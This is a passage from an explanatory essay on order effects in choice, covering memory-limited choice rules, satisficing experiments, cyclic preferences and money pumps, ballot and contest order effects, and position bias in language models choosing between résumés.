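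This argument assumes that only states are scarce. In the model, viewing another flat and working out what it is worth take the tenant no time or effort. Kellogg Insight's *Decisions, Decisions* (2012), an account of the research for general readers, adds that Salant leaves out shortage of time. If viewings took time or effort, a tenant with a perfect memory would also stop early, and the order of the flats would matter to her for a reason other than limited memory. To find out whether order effects come from limited states, researchers would need to know whether people avoid rules with many states, and whether their mistakes disappear when they no longer have to keep track of anything.

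### Do people avoid rules with many states?

Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested the idea that people find states burdensome to track. Their participants repeatedly chose between two buttons. Whichever button a participant tried first gave 65 points every time. The other also gave a fixed number of points, equally likely to be 0, 65 or 100, and the participant could find out which only by trying it. After each choice, the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending.

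The other button pays 55 points on average, less than the safe 65, but trying it is still the best policy. A bad result costs one turn, because the participant can go back, whereas a good result lasts for the rest of the game. To follow this policy, a person has to know which button she started with and whether she has already tried the other and got nothing, which takes four states. She can save one at no cost in money by starting every game with the same button. She can save more by never trying the second button or by pressing at random, but both lose money. (In these counts, the state alone fixes the next action, so they are not directly comparable with Salant's.)

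Banovetz and Oprea compared two groups of 60 people, each of whom played 20 games. One group had to keep track of everything themselves. The letters that worked the buttons changed every turn, as did their position on the screen, so nobody could rest a finger on a key as a reminder. The other group saw the same screen, but it also showed what each button paid once they had tried it.

In the later games, 35 per cent of the first group followed a best policy, against 72 per cent of the second. About 42 per cent of the first group pressed in a way that ignored what had happened before, compared with 3 per cent of the second. Misunderstanding the instructions doesn't account for the gap, because among people who made at most one mistake in a quiz on them, 50 per cent of the first group and 85 per cent of the second followed a best policy.

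Among people in that well-informed subgroup who followed a best policy, 75 per cent of those who had to keep track themselves used the version with three states, always starting with the same button. When the screen kept track for them, 79 per cent used the version with four. Both versions earn the same, and people are unlikely to start with the same button game after game by accident, so they seem to have chosen the three-state version deliberately to have less to keep track of. Adding a distracting second task doubled the time people took but did not systematically change which rules they used.

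This is good evidence for Salant's premise but weaker evidence for his conclusion, because participants had no list of options to read and the experiment did not measure order effects. It is also uncertain how much of the difficulty comes from memory in the everyday sense. In earlier work that Banovetz and Oprea discuss, people would pay as much to avoid following a complicated rule when they could see the full history of events on the screen as when they could see only the latest event. That suggests that the effort lies mainly in having many different responses ready, and less in recalling the past. The display in the button experiment may have helped because it not only recorded the past but also let participants see at once, from the two payoffs, what to do. A tenant who writes down every address may still find maximising hard, because most of the work is identifying and noting the best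 flat so far.

### When looking is the hard part

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, studied the effort of working out what each option is worth, which Salant leaves out. They asked students at New York University to choose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions. Everyone prefers more money to less, so the researchers always knew which option was best. In an ordinary version without a time limit, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option almost 38 per cent of the time and gave up $3.12 per round on average, or 17 per cent of what they could have had.

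Final choices alone can't show why someone missed the best option. Caplin and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the experiment, with 76 students, and recorded how each person's selection changed over up to two minutes. The computer paid each student whatever she had selected at a random moment. She learned which moment only afterwards, so she had a reason to keep her favourite option so far selected throughout.

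When students changed their selection, they nearly always moved to a larger amount. For almost 70 per cent of them, more than nine in ten changes fitted this pattern. Students also tended to stop once they held an amount above a certain level, as a satisficer does. For each condition, the table shows how often students missed the best option and the estimated stopping level, which is based on the 68 students whose changes fitted one-by-one search best.

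| Options | Operations in each sum | Missed the best option | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | $10.84 |

These thresholds correctly describe about 86 per cent of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78 per cent when they were complicated, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Caplin and colleagues also fitted a model in which students looked at every sum but made mistakes in calculating. It predicted that students would miss the best of 40 complicated sums 44 per cent of the time, but they missed it 81 per cent of the time. It also predicted that students would switch to smaller amounts more often than they did.

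The students' thresholds only partly match what a searcher would choose if she weighed the effort of each sum against its benefit. She would settle for less when the sums were harder, as the students did. But her threshold would not depend on the number of options on the screen, because the benefit of examining one more sum is the same however many there are. The students' thresholds rose when there were more options. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may bring a habit from everyday life, where a larger selection is worth exploring to learn what is available.

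Limited states can't fully explain these mistakes. The screen always showed the option a student had selected, so she didn't have to remember her favourite, though she might have had to work out its value again. Students missed better options mainly because they never got to them. The experiment doesn't test Salant's rising thresholds either, since the researchers estimated a single threshold for each condition.

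When people stop searching early, the order of a list affects their choice only if it affects the order in which they read it. About 53 per cent of the 76 students searched from the top of the screen to the bottom. They were less likely to find the best option the further down it was, while for the others Caplin and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of its position. In another experiment, with 21 people, the sums on a single screen ranged from one operation to nine, and some people worked from the simplest to the most complicated. *Enhanced Choice Experiments* (Caplin and Dean, 2010) reports that people who started at the top found the best option less often than those who started with the simple sums when it was a short sum at the bottom, and more often when it was a long sum near the top.

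Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes while they chose under time pressure. Participants were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, but they looked more often at some parts of the screen than at others, and this biased what they chose.

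## How cyclic preferences hand the decision to the order

The viewing order can determine which flat a tenant chooses if her preferences form a cycle, even when she views and remembers every flat. Suppose again that she prefers Mill Lane to Park Road for the rent, Park Road to Station Street for the light, and Station Street to Mill Lane for the commute. She uses successive choice, comparing each new flat with her current favourite.

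| Order of viewing | Favourite after two flats | She rents |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane, Park Road, Station Street | Mill Lane | Station Street |
| Park Road, Mill Lane, Station Street | Mill Lane | Station Street |
| Park Road, Station Street, Mill Lane | Park Road | Mill Lane |
| Station Street, Park Road, Mill Lane | Park Road | Mill Lane |
| Mill Lane, Station Street, Park Road | Station Street | Park Road |
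| Station Street, Mill Lane, Park Road | Station Street | Park Road |

A renter who has cyclic preferences over three flats, and who compares each new flat with her favourite so far, always rents the last one she sees. In a cycle of three, she prefers each flat to one of the others but not to the remaining one. Her favourite after two viewings is the flat she prefers to the other one she has seen, so she must prefer the third flat to it. An agent who wants to let a particular flat only has to show it last, and he doesn't need to know which way her preferences run.

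She always likes the flat she rejected first better than the one she ends up with, so she has something to regret, unlike a tenant who breaks a tie by position. Her choices also fail both consistency conditions for lists. She takes Station Street from the first list in the table, but if Mill Lane drops out, she takes Park Road. If she views Mill Lane on Saturday and the other two on Sunday, she picks Park Road on Sunday and then prefers Mill Lane to it.

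If she likes a fourth flat better than all three, she rents it wherever it comes in the order, and the cycle does no harm. If she likes it less than all three, she rents whichever of the three she sees last.

### How a sensible comparison can go round in a circle

The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a cycle of preferences among three flats, which Edward sets out in full in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*. The small flat has 40 square metres, a view of a garden and a five-minute commute. The medium one has 70 square metres, a view of a lake and woods, and an hour's commute. The large one has 100 square metres, a view of a brick wall and a half-hour commute. Thoma prefers medium to small, large to medium, and small to large. In each pair, the flat she prefers is better on two of the three counts, so anyone who chose by counting advantages would have the same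 cycle. Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majority voting can produce cycles in the same way, with three voters in place of size, view and commute.

Cycles can also arise when only money is at stake. Each of these gambles pays one of three amounts with equal probability, and their results are independent.

| Gamble | Possible payments | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | £2, £4 or £9 | £5 |
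| B | £1, £6 or £8 | £5 |
| C | £3, £5 or £7 | £5 |

A and B have nine equally likely pairs of results. A wins the three pairs in which it pays £9 and the two in which B pays £1 and A pays £2 or £4, so it wins five out of nine. B likewise beats C in five pairs out of nine, and C beats A in five out of nine.

A person who maximises expected value finds the three gambles equally good. Her ranking is complete and transitive, and adding a penny to every payment from B would make B her unique favourite. A person who wants the best chance of winning each comparison has a strict preference in every pair, and the extra penny would change none of these preferences. Expected value cannot produce cyclic preferences because it gives each gamble a single score, whereas a gamble's chance of winning depends on the gamble it is compared with.

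Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, imagine a fund manager who rewards the broker whose portfolio performs best over the next year. A broker who wants the reward should consider her chance of winning, and if she compares portfolios in pairs, she may find a cycle. The mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula described this paradox in 1959, using the strength of steel bars as an example. They showed that in a cycle of three independent gambles, the probabilities of each beating the next cannot all exceed about 62 per cent.

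A third source of cycles is the habit of ignoring small differences. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022) gives the example of Fred, who is on his way to buy a slice of pizza for $2 when he thinks of a plate of spaghetti for $4. He hardly cares about the extra $2 and likes spaghetti much better, so he switches. He then thinks of a saltimbocca for $6 and switches again for the same reason. But the saltimbocca costs $4 more than the pizza, which does matter to him, and he would rather have the pizza. In another of Baumann's examples, a customer asks for a cheap radio at 9.99. The salesperson offers one with a tape deck for 14.99, then one with a CD player as well for 19.99, and in similar steps can lead the customer to a stereo and television for 199.99. If the salesperson had started by comparing the most expensive model with the cheapest, the sale would have ended much sooner.

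Baumann argues that Fred is not irrational, because whichever meal he chooses, he likes another better, and nobody can blame him for failing to do the impossible. He contrasts Fred with Kurt, who cares only about taste and still prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana. Kurt's cycle is hard to understand, but Fred's arises because he cares about both price and quality, and two small differences in price can matter much more together than separately.

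This is a better defence of Fred's preferences than of successive choice. Whichever meal he chooses, there is another he prefers, but he can still prevent the order in which meals occur to him from determining his choice.

### Choosing without a best option

When preferences form a cycle, every option loses to some other, so a maximiser has no best option to choose from the full menu, even though she has a clear preference between any two.

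She could use a rule that compares all the options at once. If she wants to win, for example, she could choose the gamble most likely to pay more than both of the others. The three gambles have 27 equally likely combinations of results. A and B each pay the most in ten of them, and C pays the most in seven. If she breaks the tie by comparing A with B, she chooses A, whatever order she hears the gambles in.

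The drawback of this protection is a menu effect. She takes A from all three, but if B is not on offer, she takes C, because C beats A in five cases out of nine. Every such rule has this drawback. Suppose a rule follows a person's cyclic preferences whenever she has two options, and picks *x* when she has all three. One of the others, *y*, beats *x* in a pair, so if the third option is removed, she switches from *x* to *y*, although she had not chosen the removed option. By Salant's theorem, such a rule also needs more memory states than maximising does.

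The broker can justify the menu effect because a second rival gives her another portfolio to beat, which changes what it takes to win. The tenant can't justify it this way, because whether Station Street suits her better than Mill Lane should not depend on whether Park Road is available. She could give every flat a total score for rent, light and commute and take the highest, but that would remove the cycle by reversing at least one of her preferences between pairs. It would not show her how to choose while keeping all of them.

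### The money pump

A cycle can also cost a person money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes a job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. She has contract A, and the dean is open to bribes.

1. She prefers C to A, so she pays $20 to exchange A for C.
2. She prefers B to C, so she pays $20 to exchange C for B.
3. She prefers A to B, so she pays $20 to exchange B for A.

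The candidate is back where she started with $60 less, and the dean can begin again. The argument goes back to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955). It assumes that she prefers each new contract strongly enough to pay $20 for it. Because her preference is strict each time, refusing a swap would go against it, whereas a person swapping incomparable options can refuse without going against any preference.

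An obvious reply is that she should foresee the loss. Suppose the dean announces the three exchanges in advance and will leave as soon as she refuses one. She knows that she would accept the third. Accepting the second would therefore leave her with A and $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with C and $20 poorer. She prefers C to A, so she would refuse the second. The first exchange would then get her C for $20, which she prefers to keeping her old contract, A, so she accepts it and the money pump stops after one payment.

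In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Wlodek Rabinowicz shows that foresight does not protect against a sufficiently persistent exploiter. Suppose the dean comes to her three times, whatever she answers, and each time offers to swap her current contract for the one she prefers to it, for a $20 fee.

- At the third meeting she accepts, because nothing follows it.
- At the second, accepting moves her two steps round the cycle by the end and refusing moves her one. The contract two steps on is the one she prefers, so she accepts.
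- At the first, accepting leads through C and B back to A, at a cost of $60. Refusing leads to C at the second meeting and B at the third, at a cost of $40. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she accepts.

She foresees everything and still pays $60 for the contract she already had.

This reasoning requires the candidate to decide what to do now by predicting what she would do at points she could reach only by acting irrationally. If she had already acted irrationally once, it is unclear why she should trust herself not to do so again. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) try to avoid this problem by using sequences in which the reasoning always leads her to a choice that ends the sequence.

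Suppose the candidate holds A and the dean will offer her, in turn, A with a $20 charge, then B, then C. He stops when she accepts, and if she refuses all three, she keeps A at no charge. At the last offer she would take C over A. At the second offer she would take B, because refusing leads to C. At the first she takes A with the charge, because refusing leads to B, so she pays $20 to keep what she already had.

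She can reach this result without assuming that she would still choose rationally after a mistake. If it were rational to refuse the first two offers, she would reach the third without having made a mistake and would take C, but then it was not rational to refuse B. So if it is rational to refuse the first offer, she will accept the second and get B. She likes B less than A with the charge, so refusing the first offer is not rational either.

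The candidate could still protect herself with the rule from the case of incomparable options, never to take an option worse than one she has turned down. In the original pump, she gives up A for C and then refuses B, because she has turned down A and prefers it to B. The rule is harder to follow here than in the incomparable case, because she must refuse B even though she strictly prefers it to C. Someone with incomparable options uses the rule to settle a choice that her preferences leave open.

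Her choice still depends on the order when she follows the rule. With three options in a cycle, the last one now always loses, whereas it always won without the rule. She keeps the winner of the first pair. The third option beats that winner but loses to the option she has already turned down, so she refuses it.

### Tversky's gambles

This matters in practice only if people have cyclic preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce them using the same kind of threshold as in Fred's case. His example is an employer who considers intelligence much more important than experience but does not fully trust the test scores. If two candidates differ by more than three IQ points, she hires the brighter one, and otherwise the more experienced one. If three candidates score 120, 122 and 124, and those with lower scores have more experience, she prefers the first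 to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

Tversky built five gambles on this pattern.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances only as black sectors on a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these differences when comparing neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference between *a* and *e* and choose the better chance.

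Tversky first tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between every pair of gambles 20 times in all, knowing that they would play one of their choices for money. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had cycles, and all the violations of transitivity ran in the expected direction.

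The first student chose *a* over *b* in 15 of 20 trials, *b* over *c* in 17, *c* over *d* in 16, and *d* over *e* in 17. But he chose *e* over *a* in 17. If he had gone through the gambles from *e* to *a* by successive choice, following his usual preference each time, he would have ended with *a*, the gamble with the lowest expected value. Moving *e* to the end of that list would have led him to end with *e* instead.

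The students did not notice that their preferences were cyclic. One explained that he went by the prize when the chances of winning were close and by the chances when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the student said he did not think so but was not sure. The effect depended on the spacing of the gambles. Of 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original set, compared with six when Tversky widened the gaps between the chances and eight when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes.

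### Cycles or changes of mind?

Tversky's standard counts a preference by majority, and majorities can form a cycle even if the person's preferences are never cyclic at any one moment. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week. The adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times out of 30. She explains that she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the nearer meeting place. Her ranking is transitive on any given day, but the majorities across the three days form a cycle.

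Such changes can explain only some patterns of choice. Any transitive ranking disagrees with at least one of the three preferences in a cycle, so a person who switches between transitive rankings can follow the cycle in at most two thirds of her choices on average. Regenwetter and colleagues express this limit as an inequality. If P(x, y) is the probability of choosing *x* over *y*, then for any three options P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1. The adviser is exactly at the limit, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another adviser, who chooses *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* 90 per cent of the time but *x* over *z* only 70 per cent of the time, looks more sensible but exceeds the limit, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

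The same reasoning applies to Tversky's first student. A transitive ranking can agree with at most four of the five links in his cycle, so if his ranking shifted between choices, he could still follow the cycle in up to 80 of 100 choices on average. He followed it in 82, and chance could easily account for the other two.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to all eight students, six were over the limit, but only one by a statistically significant margin. Iverson and Falmagne had found in 1985 that Tversky used the wrong statistical distribution, and that under the right one, too, only one of his violations was significant. In 2005, Myung and others reanalysed the data with Bayesian methods and favoured Tversky's account, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that this analysis did not consider the possibility that the students' rankings were transitive but shifted.

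Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They raised the prizes to 2007 prices and added a set of gambles with equal expected values and another with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Each student made 818 choices. One student exceeded the limit significantly in both sets with cash prizes, and nobody did with the non-cash prizes.

These results remove most of the support that Tversky's data seemed to give to cyclic preferences, but they do not show that preferences are transitive. The test uses only overall proportions, in which opposite cycles can cancel out. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, gives an example in which two thirds of the people have cyclic preferences, half of them in each direction, and the test detects no violation of transitivity. The test also assumes that a person's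 repeated choices are independent of one another, which Birnbaum and others have found to be false.

Birnbaum instead asks people every question twice and looks at their whole pattern of answers. His *true and error* model assumes that each person has a true preference in every pair and sometimes gives the wrong answer by accident. The true preferences may or may not form a cycle. Suppose people err on one answer in five. A person with a given cycle then shows it both times with probability 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. A person with transitive preferences has to make the same mistake twice to show that cycle both times, which has a probability of at most 0.2² × 0.8⁴, or 1.6 per cent. Repeated cycles are therefore much better evidence of cyclic preferences than single ones.

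Studies that used this method before 2020 found cycles in small but statistically significant numbers, according to Birnbaum.

### Gambles designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna thought that earlier researchers had seldom found cycles because they had no good guide to which gambles to use. They used Steinhaus and Trybula's paradox to design 11 sets of three gambles, one of them a control. In the set that produced the most cycles, X paid £15, £15 or £3 with equal chances, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5 with equal chances. They asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to choose from every pair, rank each set of three, and then do both again. Each student played one of the chosen gambles for real money.

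About 26 per cent of the answers to the ten main sets formed cycles, compared with 6 per cent in the control set. The 26 per cent is weak evidence on its own, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles, and people who tossed coins would produce them a quarter of the time. The repetitions provide stronger evidence. Students gave the same pattern both times in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of those patterns were cycles. The 51 students who changed their answers least had more cycles on average than the other 49, but one would expect the opposite if carelessness were the cause.

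Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one that the theory behind the design predicted. Someone who wanted the best chance of winning would choose X over Y (the certain £10), Y over Z, and Z over X. In the set described above, no student made those choices twice, but 26 students twice made the opposite ones, choosing Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z.

Birnbaum's reanalysis found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets. He estimated that 51, 34 and 38 per cent of the students had truly cyclic preferences in these sets, all in the unexpected direction. The average for that direction across all 11 sets was 18 per cent. He thinks the pattern fits regret theory better, in which a large difference between what a person gets and what she would otherwise have got has a disproportionate influence on her choice. This explanation requires people to compare payments in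 the same positions on the screen. As Birnbaum understands the design, those positions never changed, so the data cannot show whether this explanation is right.

The estimate of 51 per cent is the least secure of the three. It comes from the set with the £10 certainty, where the model fits poorly because 33 students abandoned the cycle in the second round and only 13 adopted it. Between the rounds, they had ranked all three gambles, which forces a transitive order and may have changed their minds. The model fits the other two sets well.

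Students chose Z over the certain £10 in 129 of 200 direct choices, but in 97 of those 129 cases the student ranked the £10 above Z when X was also available. Butler and Pogrebna use the rankings as a further test of whether students have transitive preferences that shift at random. If they do, the £10 should not come first among the three options more often than it beats Z alone, because anyone who ranks it first must also prefer it to Z. It came first in 48.5 per cent of rankings but beat Z in only 35.5 per cent of pairs. This rules out transitive preferences that only shift at random, but a transitive ranking that depended on the menu could produce the same result.

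More recent evidence also suggests that some cycles are real. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use how long people take to decide, as well as how often they choose each option, to separate preferences from noise. In two datasets, they find that a substantial proportion of transitivity violations are genuine and that no model combining transitive preferences with noisy choices can account for them.

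True cycles therefore exist, but their frequency depends so heavily on the options that no single figure describes it. Very few people show cycles with most of the gambles researchers have tested, while a third or more may do so with a few sets designed to produce them. Even with those sets, small changes to the payoffs can make cycles much less common. When Butler and Pogrebna modified the set with the £10 certainty by swapping the lowest payments of X and Z and raising the top prize to £30, the number of cycles fell from 119 in 200 to 42. An agent who can only rearrange the flats on his books will rarely meet a tenant whose cycle he can exploit, though he would have a better chance if he could also choose which flats to list.

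## Evidence that the order of options changes choices

Few tenants have a cycle that an agent can exploit, but researchers have found order effects in choices of flights, politicians, skaters and wines. Whether these effects count against maximising depends on their cause. Suppose most of an agent's tenants rent the first flat he shows them. They might have any of these reasons:

- They assume that he shows his best flat first.
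- They stop before they have seen the others.
- They find the flats equally good, or nearly so, and take the first to settle the matter.
- They remember the first flat better than the later ones.
- They come to like a flat more because they saw it first.

A tenant who trusts the agent, stops early, forgets a flat or settles a tie may still have a sound ranking of the flats, and she loses little by taking the first of two nearly equal ones. The ranking itself depends on the order only if she likes a flat more because she saw it first. The simple case for immunity to order effects rules out this possibility.

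### Flights on a screen

In the early 1980s, travel agents in the United States booked flights through computer systems that belonged to airlines. American Airlines owned Sabre, the largest. According to Salant, a 1981 internal study by the airline found that agents booked the first flight on the screen 53 per cent of the time, and a flight on the first screen almost 92 per cent of the time. American could therefore win bookings by moving its own flights up the list. Smaller airlines accused American and United, which owned the second-largest system, of doing this, and the federal government began to regulate how the systems displayed flights.

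The two percentages don't measure an order effect by themselves, because we don't know how often agents would have booked the same flights if they had been listed lower down. If Sabre put the most convenient flight at the top, an agent who compared every flight would often book the top one too. Separating the effect of order from that of convenience would require showing agents the same flights in different orders. Even if order did matter, agents may never have opened the second screen, or may have seen little difference between two flights half an hour apart. They were also booking for customers, who bore many of the consequences if an agent stopped looking too soon.

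Trusting the order is often sensible. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of a search engine, whose top results may be the most popular or relevant. It is less sensible when whoever sets the order has other aims. Salant says that advisers tell restaurant managers to put their most profitable dishes first, second and last on the menu. A diner who orders the first dish because she thinks it is the chef's best has misjudged the manager's motives, but she is still trying to get the best dish and may rank dishes perfectly well.

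### Names on a ballot

Elections provide better evidence when officials randomise or rotate the names, because strong candidates are then no more likely than weak ones to be listed first. California has used a lottery to set the ballot order for statewide offices since 1975. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, analysed California's statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. Order had very little effect on major-party candidates in general elections, but it did affect them in primaries. The largest effect was in nonpartisan races, where being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by about three percentage points.

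Order matters most when party labels don't help voters tell the candidates apart. This is consistent with the effect coming from voters who have no strong preference, or who know too little to form one. Even a few such voters can produce an effect. If three voters in a hundred choose whoever is listed first and the rest ignore the order, being listed first adds three percentage points to a candidate's vote share.

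An advantage of a few percentage points can decide an election. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* summarises a study by Jonathan Koppell and Jennifer Steen of the 1998 Democratic primary in New York City, where the order of candidates' names rotated from precinct to precinct. In almost 90 per cent of the contests, candidates received a larger share of the vote where they were listed first than where they were listed lower. In almost a tenth of those contests, the gain from being listed first was larger than the winner's margin of victory.

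Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, looked at who won city council and school board elections in California. The first candidate on the ballot won four to five percentage points more often than would be expected if order made no difference. The advantage was larger when there were more candidates and for better candidates. It was about the same for councils and school boards, and whether or not a seat was open.

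Voters in these elections often had several votes, because several seats were available. A satisficing voter might read down the ballot, vote for each acceptable candidate and stop when she had no votes left. This would explain why better candidates gain more from coming first, since more voters find them acceptable. But this behaviour would hurt candidates at the bottom most, whereas Salant says that those in the middle lose most. An earlier version of the study, *The Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order-Effects*, also rejects running out of votes as the only cause.

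Some voters may not be evaluating the candidates. Atsusaka, in *Analyzing ballot order effects when voters rank candidates*, distinguishes people who vote for a candidate because of the candidate's position on the ballot from people who fill in a grid of rankings as a geometric pattern, such as a diagonal line. Ballot data can't separate all these habits, but these results could occur even if no voter thought better of a candidate for being listed first.

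### Contests judged in sequence

In several contests where each judge gives every contestant a numerical mark, the marks tend to rise as the contest goes on, which gives the last few contestants an advantage. Rubinstein and Salant cite a 2005 study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the World Figure Skating Competition and the Eurovision Song Contest, and work by others on synchronised swimming and on the Queen Elisabeth Contest for violin and piano. Because the judges assess every contestant, this order effect can't come from options that nobody examined.

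Rising marks are most convincing as evidence of an order effect where a draw sets the order, because otherwise stronger contestants might be performing later. Salant suggests that memory may be the cause, because a judge can recall the last performance more easily than the earlier ones. That is plausible if judges compare everyone at the end, but if they mark each performance as soon as it finishes, every performance is equally fresh. Judges might instead hold back their highest marks early on in case someone better appears.

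Ties can't explain the pattern either, because a judge who thinks two contestants are equally good can give them the same mark. Contests are therefore the best evidence from outside the laboratory that order can change an evaluation. The organisers maximise, because they give the prize to the contestant with the highest total. But if a skater would have earned more for the same performance an hour later, who gets the highest total depends partly on the draw for starting order.

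### Seven papers and five glasses of wine

In the laboratory, researchers can choose options that rule out some explanations. Rubinstein and Salant asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine that they edited a law journal and had room for one more article. Seven papers on different subjects, arbitrarily numbered 1 to 7, had passed review, but the editor had time to read only three before deciding. The table shows the percentage of the 131 students who chose to read each paper. If they had picked at random, each figure would have been about 43 per cent.

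| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would read it | 79% | 61% | 54% | 39% | 14% | 20% | 34% |

About 39 per cent of the students chose the first three papers, and 19 per cent chose the first, the middle and the last. An editor who publishes the best of the three she reads is maximising over those three, but paper 5 will seldom be among them. The question was hypothetical, so the students had nothing to lose by answering carelessly. But even a careful editor would have had no better way to choose, because the numbers contained no information about the papers.

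Rubinstein and Salant point out that such habits can make an option more popular when others join the list. Suppose the best of seven job candidates is fifth in alphabetical order. An employer who chooses three to interview the way the students chose papers will probably miss her. If two more candidates join at the end of the alphabet, she is in the middle of nine, and an employer who interviews the first, middle and last will see her. The added candidates would improve her chances even though the employer's ranking of the candidates had not changed.

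In *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) told 142 people in Ontario that they would taste different local wines of one grape variety. Each person tasted two, three, four or five glasses, one at a time, and then named a favourite. All the glasses held the same wine, so they did not differ in quality.

With two glasses, about 70 per cent of people preferred the first. The first wine also beat the second and third in longer sequences, and with four or five glasses the last wine had an advantage over those just before it. This recency effect came from the 69 people who scored higher on a questionnaire about wine, while the other 73 showed only a primacy effect, an advantage for the first wine. The primacy effect was no weaker among the higher scorers, and with two or three glasses it was larger.

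Mantonakis and colleagues explain both effects by successive choice, in which a taster compares each new wine with her current favourite. Suppose she keeps her favourite 70 per cent of the time. The last wine then has a 30 per cent chance of being the final favourite, however many came before it, while the first is the final favourite only if she keeps it after every comparison. The table gives each wine's chance.

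| Glasses | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | | | |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% | | |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% | |
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

So one bias towards the current favourite can produce a primacy effect in short sequences and a recency effect in long ones. To fit their results almost perfectly, Mantonakis and colleagues had to assume that later favourites are harder to displace. They also suggest that people who knew less about wine stopped making every comparison, which would explain why the last wine had no advantage among them. They chose these assumptions after seeing the data, so the close fit supports their model only modestly. The model also predicts a small recency effect with three glasses, which the experts did not show.

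Nobody in this experiment could choose a worse wine, so the results don't count against maximising. They also don't show how large the bias is. To measure it, researchers would have to make the second wine gradually better until people preferred it as often as the first. The first glass may also have tasted better because the palate was fresher. Someone who bought a case for that reason would have judged the glasses correctly but been wrong about how the wine would taste at home.

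Other experiments suggest that order can change how people weigh the features of an option. Rubinstein and Salant describe work by David Houston, Steven Sherman and Sara Baker (1989), who showed people two options in turn. People tended to prefer the second option when the two shared drawbacks but had different attractions, and the first when they shared attractions but had different drawbacks. This makes sense if people focus on what is new about the second option and so give its unique features more weight than those of the first. A tenant choosing between two noisy flats would then rent the second for its balcony, giving less weight to the first one's garden because she saw it earlier, even though she still remembers it.

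### Ties and distortions in language models

In people, it is hard to tell whether the order of options breaks a tie or distorts a preference, because nobody can answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering earlier answers. A language model can, so *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) used language models to separate the two.

Yin and colleagues varied the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its answers are. At temperature 0 the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and at higher temperatures it gives less probable ones more often. They showed the model each pair of options, *a* and *b*, equally often in both orders, and sorted its preferences into three kinds.

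- A preference for *a* is *robust* if the model picks *a* in both orders at temperature 0, and more than half the time at temperature 1.
- It is *fragile* if the model goes by position at temperature 0, so that each option wins half the time, but picks *a* more than half the time at temperature 1.
- The model is *indifferent* if each option wins half the time at both temperatures.

Randomness can reveal a preference. Suppose *a* is worth 5 to the model, *b* is worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. At temperature 0 the model takes *a* from the list (*a*, *b*), because 5.2 is more than 5.1, and *b* from (*b*, *a*), so it looks indifferent. Suppose temperature 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4, uniformly distributed, to the first option. The model then takes *a* from (*a*, *b*) 62.5 per cent of the time and *b* from (*b*, *a*) 87.5 per cent of the time. Across both orders it takes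 *b* 62.5 per cent of the time, so it has a fragile preference for *b*. The example works like the tenant's bonus for her current favourite.

Yin and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on choosing the stronger of two résumés and the better of two colours for a child's room. For each task, they made four sets of options, ranging from very good to poor, and deliberately paired options the model judged close in quality. The table shows how often each model chose the first résumé at temperature 1.

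| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
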